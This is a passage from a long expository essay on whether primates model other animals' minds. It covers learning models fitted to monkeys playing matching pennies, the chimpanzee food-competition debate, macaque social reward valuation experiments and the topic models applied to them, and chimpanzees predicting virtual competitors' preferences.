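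Even without this conflict, the analysis could not show whether the monkeys tracked their opponent, because a monkey's choice and its result together reveal what the computer chose. Harré shows that, after accounting for the monkey's last choice, one can attribute the remaining information equally well to the reward or the computer's choice.

Harré also found that the monkeys used a small amount of information from two rounds back, though more than appeared in randomised versions of the records. A rule based only on the last round is therefore incomplete, but it leaves out relatively little.

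### A neural network that looks for the rule

Liu, Miller and Seo (2024), in *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, trained recurrent neural networks to predict the choices of three monkeys playing matching pennies. These networks carry a set of numbers from one round to the next and update them after each choice and result. Ordinary recurrent networks can imitate an animal well, but it is usually hard to tell what their numbers represent. Liu and colleagues used "disentangled" networks, which update each number separately. Training penalises these networks for the information they keep or pass on, so they end up with only a few active numbers. Researchers can then examine the rule that updates each one.

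The networks were better than a reward-learning model with fading values at predicting choices they had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues also had the models play against the same kind of computer opponent that the monkeys had faced. The monkeys' choices were related to both players' choices over several earlier rounds, but the most recent round had an unexpectedly weak influence. The networks reproduced this pattern better than the reward-learning model, which has trouble with it because its weights fade steadily with time, so the latest round always has the greatest influence.

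For one monkey, the network used four numbers.

| Number | What it records | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monkey's own choices | Slowly, over many rounds |
| 2 | Which side had the reward, which is also the side the computer chose | Slowly, over many rounds |
| 3 | The monkey's latest run of repeated choices | Quickly, moving back towards zero when the monkey switches |
| 4 | The latest run combined with whether the monkey just won | Quickly, encouraging a switch after a run, especially after a loss |

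Each number L follows an equation much like the one for reward learning:

new L = L + α(R − L)

The learning rate α and the target R can depend on what has just happened and on the other numbers. Three choices of the same disk move a number 14% of the way to its target if α is 0.05, and 88% of the way if α is 0.5.

Liu and colleagues interpret the first two numbers as long-term habits. They interpret the other two as short-term strategies for countering the opponent, because these strategies break up runs of choices that the computer could exploit.

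The third number is the most relevant to whether monkeys model their opponent. To work out what a 0-ToM opponent expects, a 1-ToM player would keep a similar record of its own recent choices. Influence learning would also make the monkey more likely to switch after a loss, when the opponent has just chosen the other side. But a monkey that had learned that long runs of the same choice stop being rewarded could behave in the same way. The network therefore shows that the monkey kept track of its own repetition, but not whether it did so to predict its opponent.

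### Switching between rules

An animal may also use different rules at different times. Suppose a monkey follows win-stay/lose-switch 90% of the time in half its rounds and chooses at random in the rest. A model with one fixed rule would estimate the rate at 70% throughout, which would be wrong for every round.

A hidden Markov model allows the animal's rule for choosing to change over time. It assumes that the animal is always in one of several states, each with its own rule, and estimates the probability of moving from one state to another. If the chance of leaving a state is 5% per round, the animal stays in it for 20 rounds on average. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a version in which each rule is a set of weights for influences such as recent choices and rewards.

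In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games* (2026), Aloor, Sit and colleagues applied a hidden Markov model to mice and monkeys playing the same game. *Understanding stochastic decision-making in competitive multi-agent environments* (Aloor, 2025) describes the mouse task, in which the mice licked left or right while a computer looked for patterns in their choices and rewards, much as algorithm 2 did. Over several weeks, the mice moved from biased, predictable choices to a near-random state. The monkeys had a similar state but used it differently.

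Brain imaging showed that the mice's cortex still registered each reward in the near-random state. The strength of this signal predicted the mice's next choice when rewards were guiding their choices, but not in the near-random state. Aloor and colleagues conclude that the mice became unpredictable by disconnecting rewards from future choices, without losing information about the rewards.

Monkeys and mice both enter a state in which they choose almost randomly, but this is poor evidence that monkeys reason about the other player. According to *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, mice can learn to choose this way even without an opponent, apparently without learning how the task works.

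A fitted model is poor evidence that monkeys never predict their opponent's choices. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports five experiments in which people played a version of matching pennies. They tended to rely on a model of their opponent after recent wins but chose more randomly after losses. Monkeys might likewise predict their opponent's choices in some states and stop in others. To test this, researchers could include belief learning and influence learning among the rules that a hidden Markov model can assign to its states.

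### The food-competition experiments

Researchers argued about similar explanations long before they fitted learning models to hiding games. Much of the debate concerns experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues published in 2000 and 2001. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, describe the setup. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other from separate cages, with two small walls between them. When both chimpanzees could see a piece of food, the dominant almost always got it. In the key condition, a wall hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate. The subordinate got more food in this condition, so it seemed to take into account what the dominant could see.

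The 2001 experiment tested whether subordinates also considered what the dominant had seen earlier. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) summarises the results. Subordinates behaved differently depending on whether the dominant had watched someone hide the food. In another condition, the dominant saw the food hidden but not moved to a new place, so it should have had a false belief about the food's location. If the subordinates had understood this, they could have predicted that the dominant would go to the wrong place. But they treated a misinformed dominant the same as one that had seen nothing.

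Hare and colleagues interpreted the subordinates' behaviour as evidence that chimpanzees know what others have seen. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli disagreed. In a 2007 paper, they argued that there was no evidence of anything like a theory of mind in other species. Applied to the food-competition experiments, their behaviour-reading objection has five premises:

1. An animal uses theory of mind only if it represents another animal's mental states and uses them to predict behaviour.
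2. It cannot observe those mental states directly. It has to infer them from things it can observe, such as whether the dominant was facing the food.
3. A subordinate that can make this inference must already recognise the observable situation. It could therefore skip the mental state and use a rule such as "dominants go for food that they were facing".
4. The rule predicts the same results as the idea that the subordinate knows what the dominant saw.
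5. Chimpanzees could plausibly have learned or inherited such a rule.

The experiments therefore cannot show that the subordinates attributed sight or knowledge to the dominant, and they leave open whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* uses the term "smart behaviour reading" for explanations that do not require such attributions.

### Call and Tomasello's reply

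Call and Tomasello accept that a behavioural rule can explain almost any single experiment. They mainly dispute the fifth premise, because they doubt that chimpanzees could have learned or inherited all the rules needed to explain the evidence as a whole. They list 10 studies of how chimpanzees understand goals and intentions, and 16 of how they understand perception and knowledge. These studies involve very different situations, so a sceptic would have to invent a new rule for many of them, usually without evidence that the chimpanzees had had the experiences needed to learn it.

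In one study, a person sat in a booth with her head lowered so she could not see the chimpanzee reaching for food. If she heard a door open, she looked up and took the food away. The chimpanzees had learned elsewhere which of two doors was noisy, and from the first trials they preferred to reach through the quiet one. They could not have learned this preference from the person's reactions during the test, although they might have learned earlier in life that noise attracts competitors.

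Call and Tomasello also argue that behavioural rules cannot explain imitation. In another study, a person turned on a light with a foot, either because both hands were holding something or with both hands free and no obvious reason to use a foot. Chimpanzees were more likely to copy the unusual action when the person's hands were free. A rule that predicts what people will do does not specify which of their actions to copy. This is a good argument against the simplest behavioural rules, but all the chimpanzees in the imitation studies had been raised by humans, so the results may not apply to other chimpanzees.

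Call and Tomasello point out that many of the chimpanzee studies closely follow experiments with human infants. Anyone who rejects the chimpanzee evidence because behavioural rules could explain it should reject the infant evidence too. This demand for consistency is fair, but a sceptic could meet it by accepting that both sets of experiments are inconclusive.

Subordinates did not seem to expect a misinformed dominant to go to the food's old location. This result counts against an understanding of false beliefs, and also against the rule that competitors search where they last saw food. A vaguer rule, that food is safe if the dominant did not watch it reach its present place, would still fit.

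In 2008, Call and Tomasello saw no evidence that chimpanzees understood false beliefs. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) reports that apes later passed such a test when researchers measured where they looked. A behavioural-rule explanation also applies to these experiments, which are the film experiments described at the beginning.

### Whether computational models escape the objection

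Fitting a computational model to an animal's choices does not by itself answer the objection. Every model discussed so far converts a record of earlier rounds into a probability for the next choice. An animal could follow the same rule without having the beliefs the researchers meant the equations to describe.

A 1-ToM matcher that already knows how its opponent learns uses a fading average of its own past choices to estimate the opponent's expectation that it will go left. With β = 5, it goes left 50% of the time when that average is 0.5, 9% when it is 0.6, and 3% when it is 0.68. An animal with a strong tendency to avoid whichever side it had recently chosen more often could show exactly the same percentages without knowing it had an opponent.

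Aru and Vicente describe a simplified simulation of the food-competition experiment, in which two artificial agents competed for food. The subordinate agent, trained only through rewards, usually went for food that the dominant agent could not see and avoided food that it could. Aru and Vicente conclude that agents can learn at least part of perspective-taking from rewards. A sceptic could equally conclude that an animal can succeed in the task without attributing sight to others. However, the agent had practised this task, whereas the chimpanzees choosing between the doors succeeded from the first trials.

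Models make the disagreement more precise because both sides have to state their rules and accept the same penalty for complexity. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* recommends a criterion from the psychologist Andrew Whiten as the closest to one both sides could accept. Whiten suggested treating a mental state as an "intervening variable", a single inner state that connects many observations to many responses. With four kinds of evidence that a competitor has seen some food and five possible responses, an animal would need 20 separate rules to connect them directly. It would need only nine connections if all the evidence led to one inner state that guided every response.

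The opponent's expectation in a k-ToM model is an intervening variable of this sort. But matching pennies offers only one kind of evidence, the record of past rounds, and one kind of response, a choice between two options. An inner state therefore doesn't simplify the link between them, and the game cannot show the main advantage of having one. Experiments in which an animal has to use what it has learned about an opponent in a new situation would provide better evidence.

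### Experiments that could separate the accounts

One option is to change the opponent's learning rule in the middle of a session, for example from 0-ToM to 1-ToM. The hiding game used only one program per session. In the earlier example, the matcher had gone right twice and lost both times. A 0-ToM opponent would probably go left next and a 1-ToM opponent would probably go right, so the change would reverse the matcher's best reply.

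A 2-ToM player could recognise the change within a few rounds and adjust its play in every situation at once. The reward learner described earlier would adjust much more slowly because it keeps separate values for 16 two-round histories, each of which would come up about once every 16 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.2, a value needs three updates to correct about half its error, which would take roughly 50 rounds or more. The experimenters should therefore look at what the monkey does the first time each history appears after the change.

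According to *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, rats in an earlier study first learned to predict their opponent's choices, then became more random against a stronger opponent. An animal could become more random simply because it was winning less often. If a monkey switched directly to the best reply against a new opponent, that would be better evidence that it had worked out how the opponent learned.

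Experimenters could also control what the opponent sees, as Hare and colleagues did. Suppose a monkey and its opponent both go left. In the earlier example, an influence learner then goes left again only 18% of the time, because it expects the opponent to react to its choice. If the monkey knows that the opponent could not see its choice, the influence term disappears and the probability of going left again rises to 73%. A monkey with a fixed habit of alternating would behave the same in both cases. The experimenters would also have to delay the opponent's reward, since the opponent could work out the monkey's choice from the result.

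With enough practice, a monkey could learn a behavioural rule for this game too. A stronger version would use two unfamiliar barriers, one transparent and one opaque, that the monkey had tried to look through itself. Penn and Povinelli favoured tests that depend on an animal's own experience, because the animal has had no chance to learn how others behave behind the barriers. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from this kind of test.

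A third possibility is to show the monkey a change in the opponent's rewards. In the inspection game, the monkeys never saw how much inspecting reduced the computer's reward. If a display showed this amount and it suddenly rose, a monkey that understood the opponent's incentives could expect fewer inspections and be more likely to choose the risky option in the next round. A monkey that learned only from past choices and rewards would not change its behavior until the opponent did.

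## The view that primates infer what others value

Researchers have looked for value inference mainly in social comparison, where an animal judges its own rewards against those of others. Isoda's *Socially relative reward valuation in the primate brain* describes the value of a reward in social settings as inherently relative. But a monkey may value its own water less when a neighbour gets more without inferring how much the neighbour values the water it gets.

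### How a partner's water changes the value of a monkey's own

*Social reward monitoring and valuation in the macaque brain* (Noritake, Ninomiya and Isoda, 2018) introduced a task that measures this effect. Two macaques sat face to face, 1.1 metres apart, with a flat monitor between them. An image appeared for one second. The partner then got either water or nothing, and a second later the other monkey, called the "self" monkey, also got either water or nothing. A low tone accompanied the partner's water, and a high tone accompanied the self monkey's. The monkeys made no choices, but they learned from experience what each of six images predicted.

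| Image | Self monkey's chance of water | Partner's chance of water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 75% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 25% |
| E | 20% | 50% |
| F | 20% | 75% |

A sensor on the self monkey's spout recorded how much the monkey licked while the image was on the screen. From A to C, licking increased with the monkey's own chance of water. From D to F, it decreased as the partner's chance rose, although the monkey's own chance stayed the same. Noritake and colleagues also found this drop in value in the monkeys' choices, so it was not limited to licking.

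In *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*, Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in two other monkeys, but it was small. The correlation between licking and the partner's chance of water was −0.09 in one monkey and −0.05 in the other, so the partner's chance accounted for less than 1% of the variation in licking between trials. The correlations with the monkeys' own chances were only slightly stronger (0.10 and 0.12), which suggests that licking is a noisy measure, not that the monkeys barely cared about the partner.

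### Envy or competition

The researchers' institute, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences, called the effect envy in its 2018 press release, *Neuroscience of Envy*. The review *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* interprets it as "disadvantageous inequity aversion", a dislike of getting less than someone else.

Two control conditions support a social explanation. In one, a bottle replaced the partner and collected the partner's water. In the other, the partner stayed in its chair but had no spout, so it could not drink. According to the National Institute for Physiological Sciences, the signs of envy disappeared in both. Noritake, Ninomiya and Isoda (2020), in *Representation of distinct reward variables for self and other*, more cautiously describe the effect in the second condition as much weaker or absent. The low tone still sounded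 when the partner had no spout, so the monkeys had not simply learned to dislike the tone.

However, the effect also depended on a feature of the task unrelated to fairness. The two monkeys never got water on the same trial, because the researchers wanted to imitate competition for scarce food. Each image appeared 40 times in a block, and the self monkey got water on eight trials with image D and eight with image F. With image F, the partner got water on 30 trials, so all eight of the self monkey's rewards came in the other ten. Once the partner had received no water, the self monkey's chance of getting some rose from 20% to 80%. With image D, the partner got water on only ten trials, so the self monkey's chance rose only to 8/30, or about 27%.

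A monkey that had learned this might delay licking until it saw the partner's result, especially with image F. Noritake and colleagues report that the effect depended on both the rule against double rewards and the order of the outcomes, as expected under this explanation. But the control conditions are evidence against it. If water flowed into the bottle on the same schedule, the monkey could have timed its licking the same way without a partner.

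It is also doubtful that the self monkey was inferring the partner's desire for water from its behaviour. The partner licked more when its own chance of water was higher, so its licking did show how much it expected or wanted the water. But the self monkeys rarely looked at the partner while the image was on the screen. They looked later, when the partner's result came, and for longer if the partner got water. Noritake and colleagues therefore think the monkeys mostly learned which images led to water for the partner. A monkey could learn this without considering what the water was worth to the partner.

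### What the brain recordings add

*Social Subjective Value in the Primate Midbrain* (Dal Monte, 2018) summarises recordings from two parts of the brain that were also made in the 2018 experiment. Some neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked only the self monkey's chance of water, and others only the partner's. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which help animals learn from reward, combined the two. They fired more as the self monkey's chance rose and less as the partner's rose, much as the licking did. The prefrontal signals came first, so the midbrain may have calculated the value from them.

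In 2020, the same group recorded from 379 neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, a deep brain region involved in arousal and the search for rewards. Soon after an image appeared, 139 of them responded to the monkey's own chance of water, and 29 of those also responded to the partner's chance, but in the opposite direction. By the end of the second, largely separate neurons followed the two chances, with 52 following only the monkey's own and 66 only the partner's. When the researchers silenced the region with muscimol, the partner's chance no longer had a significant effect on licking, while the monkey's own chance still had a weak effect.

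In the 2023 experiment, Noritake and colleagues used viruses to make prefrontal neurons that project to the hypothalamus sensitive to a drug, then used the drug to silence those neurons. The correlation between licking and the partner's chance of reward went from −0.09 to 0.02 in one monkey and weakened from −0.05 to −0.03 in the other. The effect of the monkeys' own chances hardly changed. This is good evidence that the pathway carries information about a partner's rewards and that this information affects behaviour.

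But the information could be only about the probability of reward. Noritake and Isoda report in *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others' reward prediction* that some prefrontal neurons signal prediction errors for the partner monkey's rewards. An observer could calculate these errors by counting how often the image led to water for the partner, without knowing whether the partner was thirsty.

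The test without a spout comes closer to separating the two. When the partner could not drink, the hypothalamic neurons that tracked its chance of getting water distinguished less between the images. So they were sensitive to the partner's access to the water, not just to its release. But the partner may have wanted the water just as much when it could not reach it.

### Three models of social comparison

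In December 2025, Taniuchi and colleagues compared three computational models, using data from one pair of monkeys in the 2018 experiment.

| Model | What the self monkey does with information about its partner |
|---|---|
| Internal Prediction Model | Infers how much the partner values its reward, then uses that estimate |
| External Comparison Model | Uses the partner's observed rewards and licking directly |
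| No Comparison Model | Ignores the partner |

Reward learning was not among them because licking did not affect who got water, so the monkeys had no choices to improve. Taniuchi and colleagues instead adapted a topic model, a method for sorting documents by subject. It treats each document as a mixture of hidden topics and each topic as a typical mixture of words. An article that often uses "goal" and "referee", for example, probably draws heavily on a sports topic. The model finds the topics from words that tend to occur together, so nobody has to label them in advance.

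Here, each "document" was one day's data for one image. Its "words" were counts, such as 30 trials with water and 10 without, along with measures of licking and a numerical description of the image. To find the topics, the program repeatedly reassigns each observation, using the probability

P(topic k) ∝ (n for k in this document + α) × (n for this word in k + β) / (n for all words in k + Wβ)

Each n is a count that excludes the observation being reassigned, and W is the number of different words. The constants α and β, both set to 1, keep every probability above zero. The first bracket is larger for topics that are already common in the document, and the fraction is larger for topics in which the word is common.

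Suppose the program is reassigning a trial with water. Topic 1 accounts for 12 other observations in the document, and 60 of its 100 reward observations overall are trials with water. Topic 2 accounts for four in the document, and 20 of its 100 are trials with water. With two possible words, water or no water, the scores are

topic 1: 13 × 61/102 = 7.8

topic 2: 5 × 21/102 = 1.0

If these were the only two topics, the trial would go to topic 1 with probability 88%.

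Taniuchi and colleagues stacked several topic models in three layers. The bottom layer sorts licking into categories. The middle layer combines these with reward counts to form new categories, which the researchers interpret as levels of subjective value. The top layer combines the value categories with the image to represent the overall situation. Information also flows back down, so what happens to the partner can change the category for the self monkey's reward.

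The Internal Prediction Model has a middle layer for each monkey. The External Comparison Model has one only for the self monkey and sends the partner's rewards and licking category directly to the top layer. The No Comparison Model includes no information about the partner.

### How well the models sorted the data

Taniuchi and colleagues randomly chose 233 of the 292 days of data to train the models and kept the other 59 for testing. They then checked how well each model's categories for the self monkey's subjective value matched the six images.

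Their measure, the Rand index, is the fraction of all possible pairs of test documents that the model sorts correctly. A pair is correct if the model groups two documents for the same image together or separates two documents for different images. Random sorting into six equal groups would get a pair right with probability (1/6)² + (5/6)² = 26/36, or 0.72. This is high because most pairs come from different images and random sorting usually separates them.

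| Model | Rand index | Categories used, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| External Comparison | 0.88 | 5 |
| Internal Prediction | 0.79 | 4 |
| No Comparison | 0.75 | 3 |
| Chance | 0.72 | 6 |

The chance level of 0.72 is too strict for models that use fewer than six categories. If a model spread its documents evenly over m categories, random sorting would score (1/6)(1/m) + (5/6)(1 − 1/m), which is 0.70 for five categories, 0.67 for four and 0.61 for three. Rescaling each score so that the model's own chance level is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives about 0.60 for External Comparison, 0.37 for Internal Prediction and 0.36 for No Comparison. The ranking stays the same, but the model that infers the partner's value then scores barely higher than the one that ignores the partner.

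The researchers also used the models to predict licking from the image alone. The External Comparison model reproduced both the rise from A to C and the fall from D to F. The No Comparison model wrongly predicted more licking for F than for E. The Internal Prediction model predicted almost the same amount for A and D.

For chances of water that the monkeys had not experienced, both models that had information about the partner predicted less licking as the partner's chance rose. The predicted decline levelled off above 50% in Internal Prediction but continued in External Comparison. Taniuchi and colleagues count this in favour of External Comparison because they expect value to keep falling. The monkeys never saw an image that gave the partner more than a 75% chance, so nobody knows how they would have responded to one.

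Taniuchi and colleagues conclude that monkeys can compare rewards without inferring what those rewards are worth to others. They suggest that using the partner's rewards directly works better because the partner's licking is noisy. A model that estimates the partner's subjective value from licking includes some of that noise, whereas the number of times the partner got water is exact.

### Why the models do not rule out value inference

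The experiment could hardly have detected value inference, because water was worth about the same to both monkeys. Suppose the self monkey values its own water at

u − kvp

where u is what the water would be worth if the partner got none, p is the partner's chance of water, v is how much the partner values it, and k is how much the self monkey minds. If v never changes, one can replace kv with a single constant. The formula then describes a monkey that pays attention only to p, and no amount of licking data could separate the two.

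Taniuchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For future experiments with people, they suggest giving the two participants different exchange rates for the same items, so that each item is worth more to one of them. With monkeys, researchers could let the partner drink before some sessions, which should lower v without changing p. A monkey that inferred how much its partner valued the water should then mind the partner's water less, while a monkey that only counted rewards should behave as before.

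The scoring is another weakness. Taniuchi and colleagues treated the six images as six levels of subjective value, but a monkey might value two of them equally. Images A and D are very similar: the chances are 25% for the self monkey and 20% for its partner in A, and the reverse in D. The Internal Prediction Model grouped these two images together and lost points for it, even though this would be the right answer if the monkey valued them equally. A high score shows that a model can tell the situations apart, but not necessarily that it describes how much the monkey values each one.

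The External Comparison Model includes one sign of what the partner wants: its licking, the same behaviour that the researchers use to measure subjective value in the self monkey. The two models with information about the partner differ only in whether they combine its licking and rewards into a separate estimate of value before using them.

Some technical choices also make the result less certain. The researchers chose the weights for different parts of the models by checking how well the models predicted licking on the test data, so the 59 days were not a fully independent test. They say these weights may partly explain why value categories in the External Comparison Model shared more information with nearly every part of the model, including parts unrelated to the partner. The researchers also used reward totals for each image, so the models had no record that the two monkeys never got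 water together, a condition the effect depended on.

The results therefore show that one pair's behaviour in this task can be explained without value inference. They provide little evidence about whether macaques can infer value when it would help them.

### Learning what objects are worth by watching

*Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* provides better evidence that monkeys connect a partner's rewards to its decisions. Two monkeys took turns choosing between pictures of objects that were rewarded with different probabilities. Each monkey had its own set of objects, and the researchers later swapped the sets. After the swap, the monkeys found the better object in fewer trials than when the objects were new to them. They did especially well if the partner had been choosing well just beforehand, so they had evidently learned from watching it.

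The monkeys looked longer at the object their partner was about to choose, which could mean that they predicted the choice. But they might have looked at it longer only because it was more valuable, which is also why the partner usually picked it.

The recordings help with this ambiguity. The researchers recorded from 205 neurons in the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe that process both value and social information. The activity of 127 neurons varied with the value of an object. In 46 neurons, activity varied with the value of the partner's objects even before the recorded monkey had earned anything from them. In a separate analysis that controlled for the objects' values, the activity of 31 neurons predicted the partner's upcoming choice and that of 37 predicted the recorded monkey's own choices. Only nine neurons predicted both.

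The researchers call some of these "simulation neurons", because their activity before the partner's choices resembled a decision in progress. A higher value for one object raised activity and a higher value for the other lowered it, as if the options were competing. The signal for the partner's choice was stronger when one object was clearly better. In 22 neurons, activity first reflected an object's value and then predicted the partner's choice. The recorded monkey learned more from watching in sessions where the neurons predicted the partner's choices more accurately.

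Unlike the drinking experiments, this one suggests how an animal could use value to predict a choice. The values were also partly specific to the partner. When the two monkeys' experiences with an object led to different estimates of its value, the neurons' activity on the partner's turns followed the estimate based on the partner's experience.

Yet both monkeys wanted the same reward, and the objects differed only in how often they had produced it. An observer could learn that an object gives the reward 70% of the time, assume that any monkey would want it, and predict the choice. The researchers' simulated circuit works in roughly this way. A single set of object-value neurons feeds two decision circuits, one for the monkey's own choices and one for its partner's, and other neurons activate one or the other depending on whose turn it is. Because the simulation has only one value for each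 object, it would make the wrong prediction for a partner with different tastes.

The recordings also show only correlations, because the researchers did not silence the simulation neurons.

### Chimpanzees and a competitor's preferences

Chimpanzees also seem to expect others to share their preferences. Schmelz, Call and Tomasello tested this in *Chimpanzees predict that a competitor's preference will match their own* (2013). The chimpanzees preferred a box with a picture of food on it to one with a picture without food, although the pictures were unrelated to the contents. When a competitor had already chosen a box out of their sight, they tended to avoid the one with the food picture, presumably because they expected it to be empty.

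A chimpanzee could predict the choices of a competitor that shares its tastes by using its own preferences as a guide, without learning anything about the competitor. To predict a competitor with different tastes, it would have to learn those tastes from the competitor's behaviour.

Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, tested this view with a video game. Chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo used a touchscreen to move through a virtual landscape and catch animals, and earned real fruit for each catch. Their virtual competitors were a gorilla, which chased dogs and ignored rabbits, and an elephant, which did the reverse. Both were faster than the chimpanzee, so it could never win a race for a competitor's favourite prey.

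In the first experiment, six chimpanzees watched and played against the competitors for nine sessions of 24 trials. To keep the chimpanzees from learning a simple rule such as "avoid the dog when the gorilla is there", the researchers included some trials with two dogs, so that the gorilla took one and the chimpanzee could catch the other. In each session, a chimpanzee could earn six rewards with each pairing of competitor and prey.

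The test offered a dog and a rabbit together for the first time. The chimpanzee had to choose before the competitor moved, and the right choice was the prey that the competitor did not want. Control trials used an antelope and a chicken. The competitors also had preferences between these, but the chimpanzees had never seen those preferences. A chimpanzee that had learned the competitors' tastes in training should have done better with the dog and rabbit than with the antelope and chicken.

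All six chimpanzees performed at chance in both kinds of trial. Each strongly favoured one side of the screen, which still earned it fruit about half the time. Most of the chimpanzees had 100 test trials, so each of these would have needed at least 61 correct choices to differ significantly from guessing. The test could therefore have missed a chimpanzee that used the competitors' preferences only occasionally.

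The second experiment, with nine other chimpanzees, was easier. A black boar replaced the dog, which had looked too much like the rabbit, and the researchers dropped the trials with two of a competitor's favourite prey. Over eight sessions, each chimpanzee faced the gorilla 32 times with a boar, which it always lost, and 32 times with a rabbit, which it could freely take. Against the elephant, it always lost the rabbit and could freely take the boar. Eight of the nine chimpanzees still chose at chance in the test, and the ninth did worse than chance.

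This second failure makes both results harder to interpret. The chimpanzees could have passed by learning which prey to avoid with each competitor, without any idea of preferences. Whatever stopped them from using that simple rule could also have kept them from showing that they understood what the competitors wanted.

Rapport Munro and colleagues consider several explanations. The chimpanzees may not have seen the figures on the screen as animals with goals, although some spat at the competitors or banged on their images after losing. One became so distressed that the researchers stopped her testing early. The chimpanzees also may not have cared enough to avoid losing, because losing to a virtual gorilla carries no risk of a fight, unlike a contest with a dominant chimpanzee. Their side preferences, perhaps related to which hand they used, may have outweighed anything they had learned.

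The researchers also point out that the chimpanzees never saw a competitor choose between two kinds of prey in training. They saw the gorilla chase a dog in one trial and ignore a rabbit in another, and had to combine these observations. In several studies with positive results, by contrast, subjects could see the preference within a single trial. For example, Rapport Munro and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Kano and Call in which apes watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two objects. When the objects swapped places and the hand stopped halfway, the apes looked more at the one it had reached for before. This result also counts against the idea that apes can work out a choice only after someone has made it.

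Two other experiments they describe come closer to testing whether chimpanzees infer what someone wants. Eckert and colleagues let chimpanzees watch two people who favoured different foods. The chimpanzees expected each person to pick their usual food, except when the person could not see what they were picking. A simple link between a person and a food would not explain the exception. In an experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues, a man reacted to the contents of two boxes with different expressions. The chimpanzees used his expressions to work out which box he had later eaten from, and searched the other. They could have learned only that people eat food they smile at, but the result does show that they can use a sign of liking to predict a choice.

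Apes do not always succeed against live competitors, however. Kaminski and colleagues had apes choose between two foods after a person had secretly taken one. If the person shared the ape's tastes, the ape should have picked its second favourite, because its favourite was probably gone. Apes of all four species tested failed to do this. They may not have understood the person's preference, or may have been unable to resist reaching for their favourite. The chimpanzees in the 2013 experiment only had to resist a picture of food, which may have been easier.

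Rapport Munro and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with eye tracking, and with training in which each competitor chooses between the two kinds of prey. If the chimpanzees looked first at the prey each competitor usually took but still headed for their favourite side of the screen, they would be predicting the competitor's choice and failing to act on the prediction.

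## How predicting a choice differs from inferring a value

Predicting a competitor's choice means estimating a probability, such as how likely the competitor is to take the grape next time, whereas inferring a value means estimating how much the competitor wants the grape. To predict a choice from that value, an animal also has to consider what else the competitor could take and what the competitor believes about its options. The inferred value is useful when the situation changes, because the animal can apply it to a choice it has never seen the competitor make.

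The table compares the hiding game in *Reading wild minds* with the drinking task that Taniuchi and colleagues modelled.

| | Hiding game | Drinking task |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity the animal may estimate | How likely the caregiver is to hide the food in each hand | How much the partner's water is worth to the partner |
| Data | Both players' past choices | Both monkeys' rewards and licking, and the image on the screen |
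| Task | A game in which each choice determines whether the animal gets food | Water arrives whatever the monkey does |
| Test of a model | How probable it makes the animal's actual choices | How well it sorts the data by image and predicts licking |

An animal in the hiding game has a reason to predict its opponent's choice, because it loses food when it is wrong, whereas a monkey in the drinking task gets the same water whether or not it understands its partner.

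Taniuchi and colleagues thought reinforcement learning unsuited to the drinking task because the monkey had no choices to improve. That justifies leaving out the part of a reward-learning model that makes choices, but not the part that updates values. The update rule, new Q = Q + α(r − Q), requires only an image and a reward. *Reading wild minds* describes learning from reward as the essence of classical conditioning, which the drinking task involves. A monkey that followed this rule would come to value images D, E and F equally, at about 0.2, because its own chance of water was 20% with each. The real monkeys licked less as the partner's chance rose, so the rule would have failed to predict their behavior, but it would have been a useful baseline.

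Taniuchi and colleagues distinguish their question from the one behind the hiding game, which they describe as how primates infer another player's actions. They also cite a study by Zaki and colleagues that combined brain scans with reinforcement-learning models to show that people can estimate others' emotional states. Neither study tested whether estimating what a reward is worth to someone else changes how much one values one's own. A macaque could therefore be good at predicting an opponent's choices and still make no such estimate when it compares rewards.

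### Grapes and carrots

Suppose a chimpanzee watches a competitor choose between a grape and a carrot ten times, and the competitor takes the grape eight times. The competitor then makes another choice out of sight, and the chimpanzee has to guess which of two covered cups still contains food.

A chimpanzee that tracks frequencies puts the chance that the grape has gone at 80%. A chimpanzee that infers preferences looks for a difference in value that would explain the competitor's choices. If G and C are the values of a grape and a carrot to the competitor, in units that make β equal to 1, the softmax rule gives

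0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G − C)))

so G − C = ln 4, or about 1.39. Using this difference to predict the next choice gives 80% again. Both chimpanzees should pick the carrot's cup, and more trials with the same foods under the same conditions would not tell them apart.

Suppose the competitor has to choose between a carrot and a banana, which neither chimpanzee has seen it eat. A chimpanzee with counts only for grapes and carrots has no basis for predicting this choice. But the other chimpanzee may have concluded that the competitor likes sweet food. If it rates the sweetness of grapes at 0.9, bananas at 0.7 and carrots at 0.3, the 0.6 difference between grapes and carrots is worth 1.39 to the competitor. The banana is 0.4 sweeter than the carrot, so it should be worth 0.92 more, and the competitor should take it 72% of the time.

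Finally, suppose the competitor eats a large bowl of grapes just before the test. If the chimpanzee thinks this lowers the value of another grape by 2, G − C becomes −0.61 and the chance that the competitor will take the grape falls to 35%.

| The competitor's options | Prediction from frequencies | Prediction from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grape or carrot | Grape, 80% | Grape, 80% |
| Banana or carrot, for the first time | Banana, 50% | Banana, 72% |
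| Grape or carrot, after a bowl of grapes | Grape, 80% | Grape, 35% |

The chimpanzee that tracks frequencies would soon catch up. If it saw the competitor take three carrots in a row, a learning rate of 0.2 would lower its estimate from 80% to 64%, then 51%, then 41%. The first trial after the meal is therefore the most informative.
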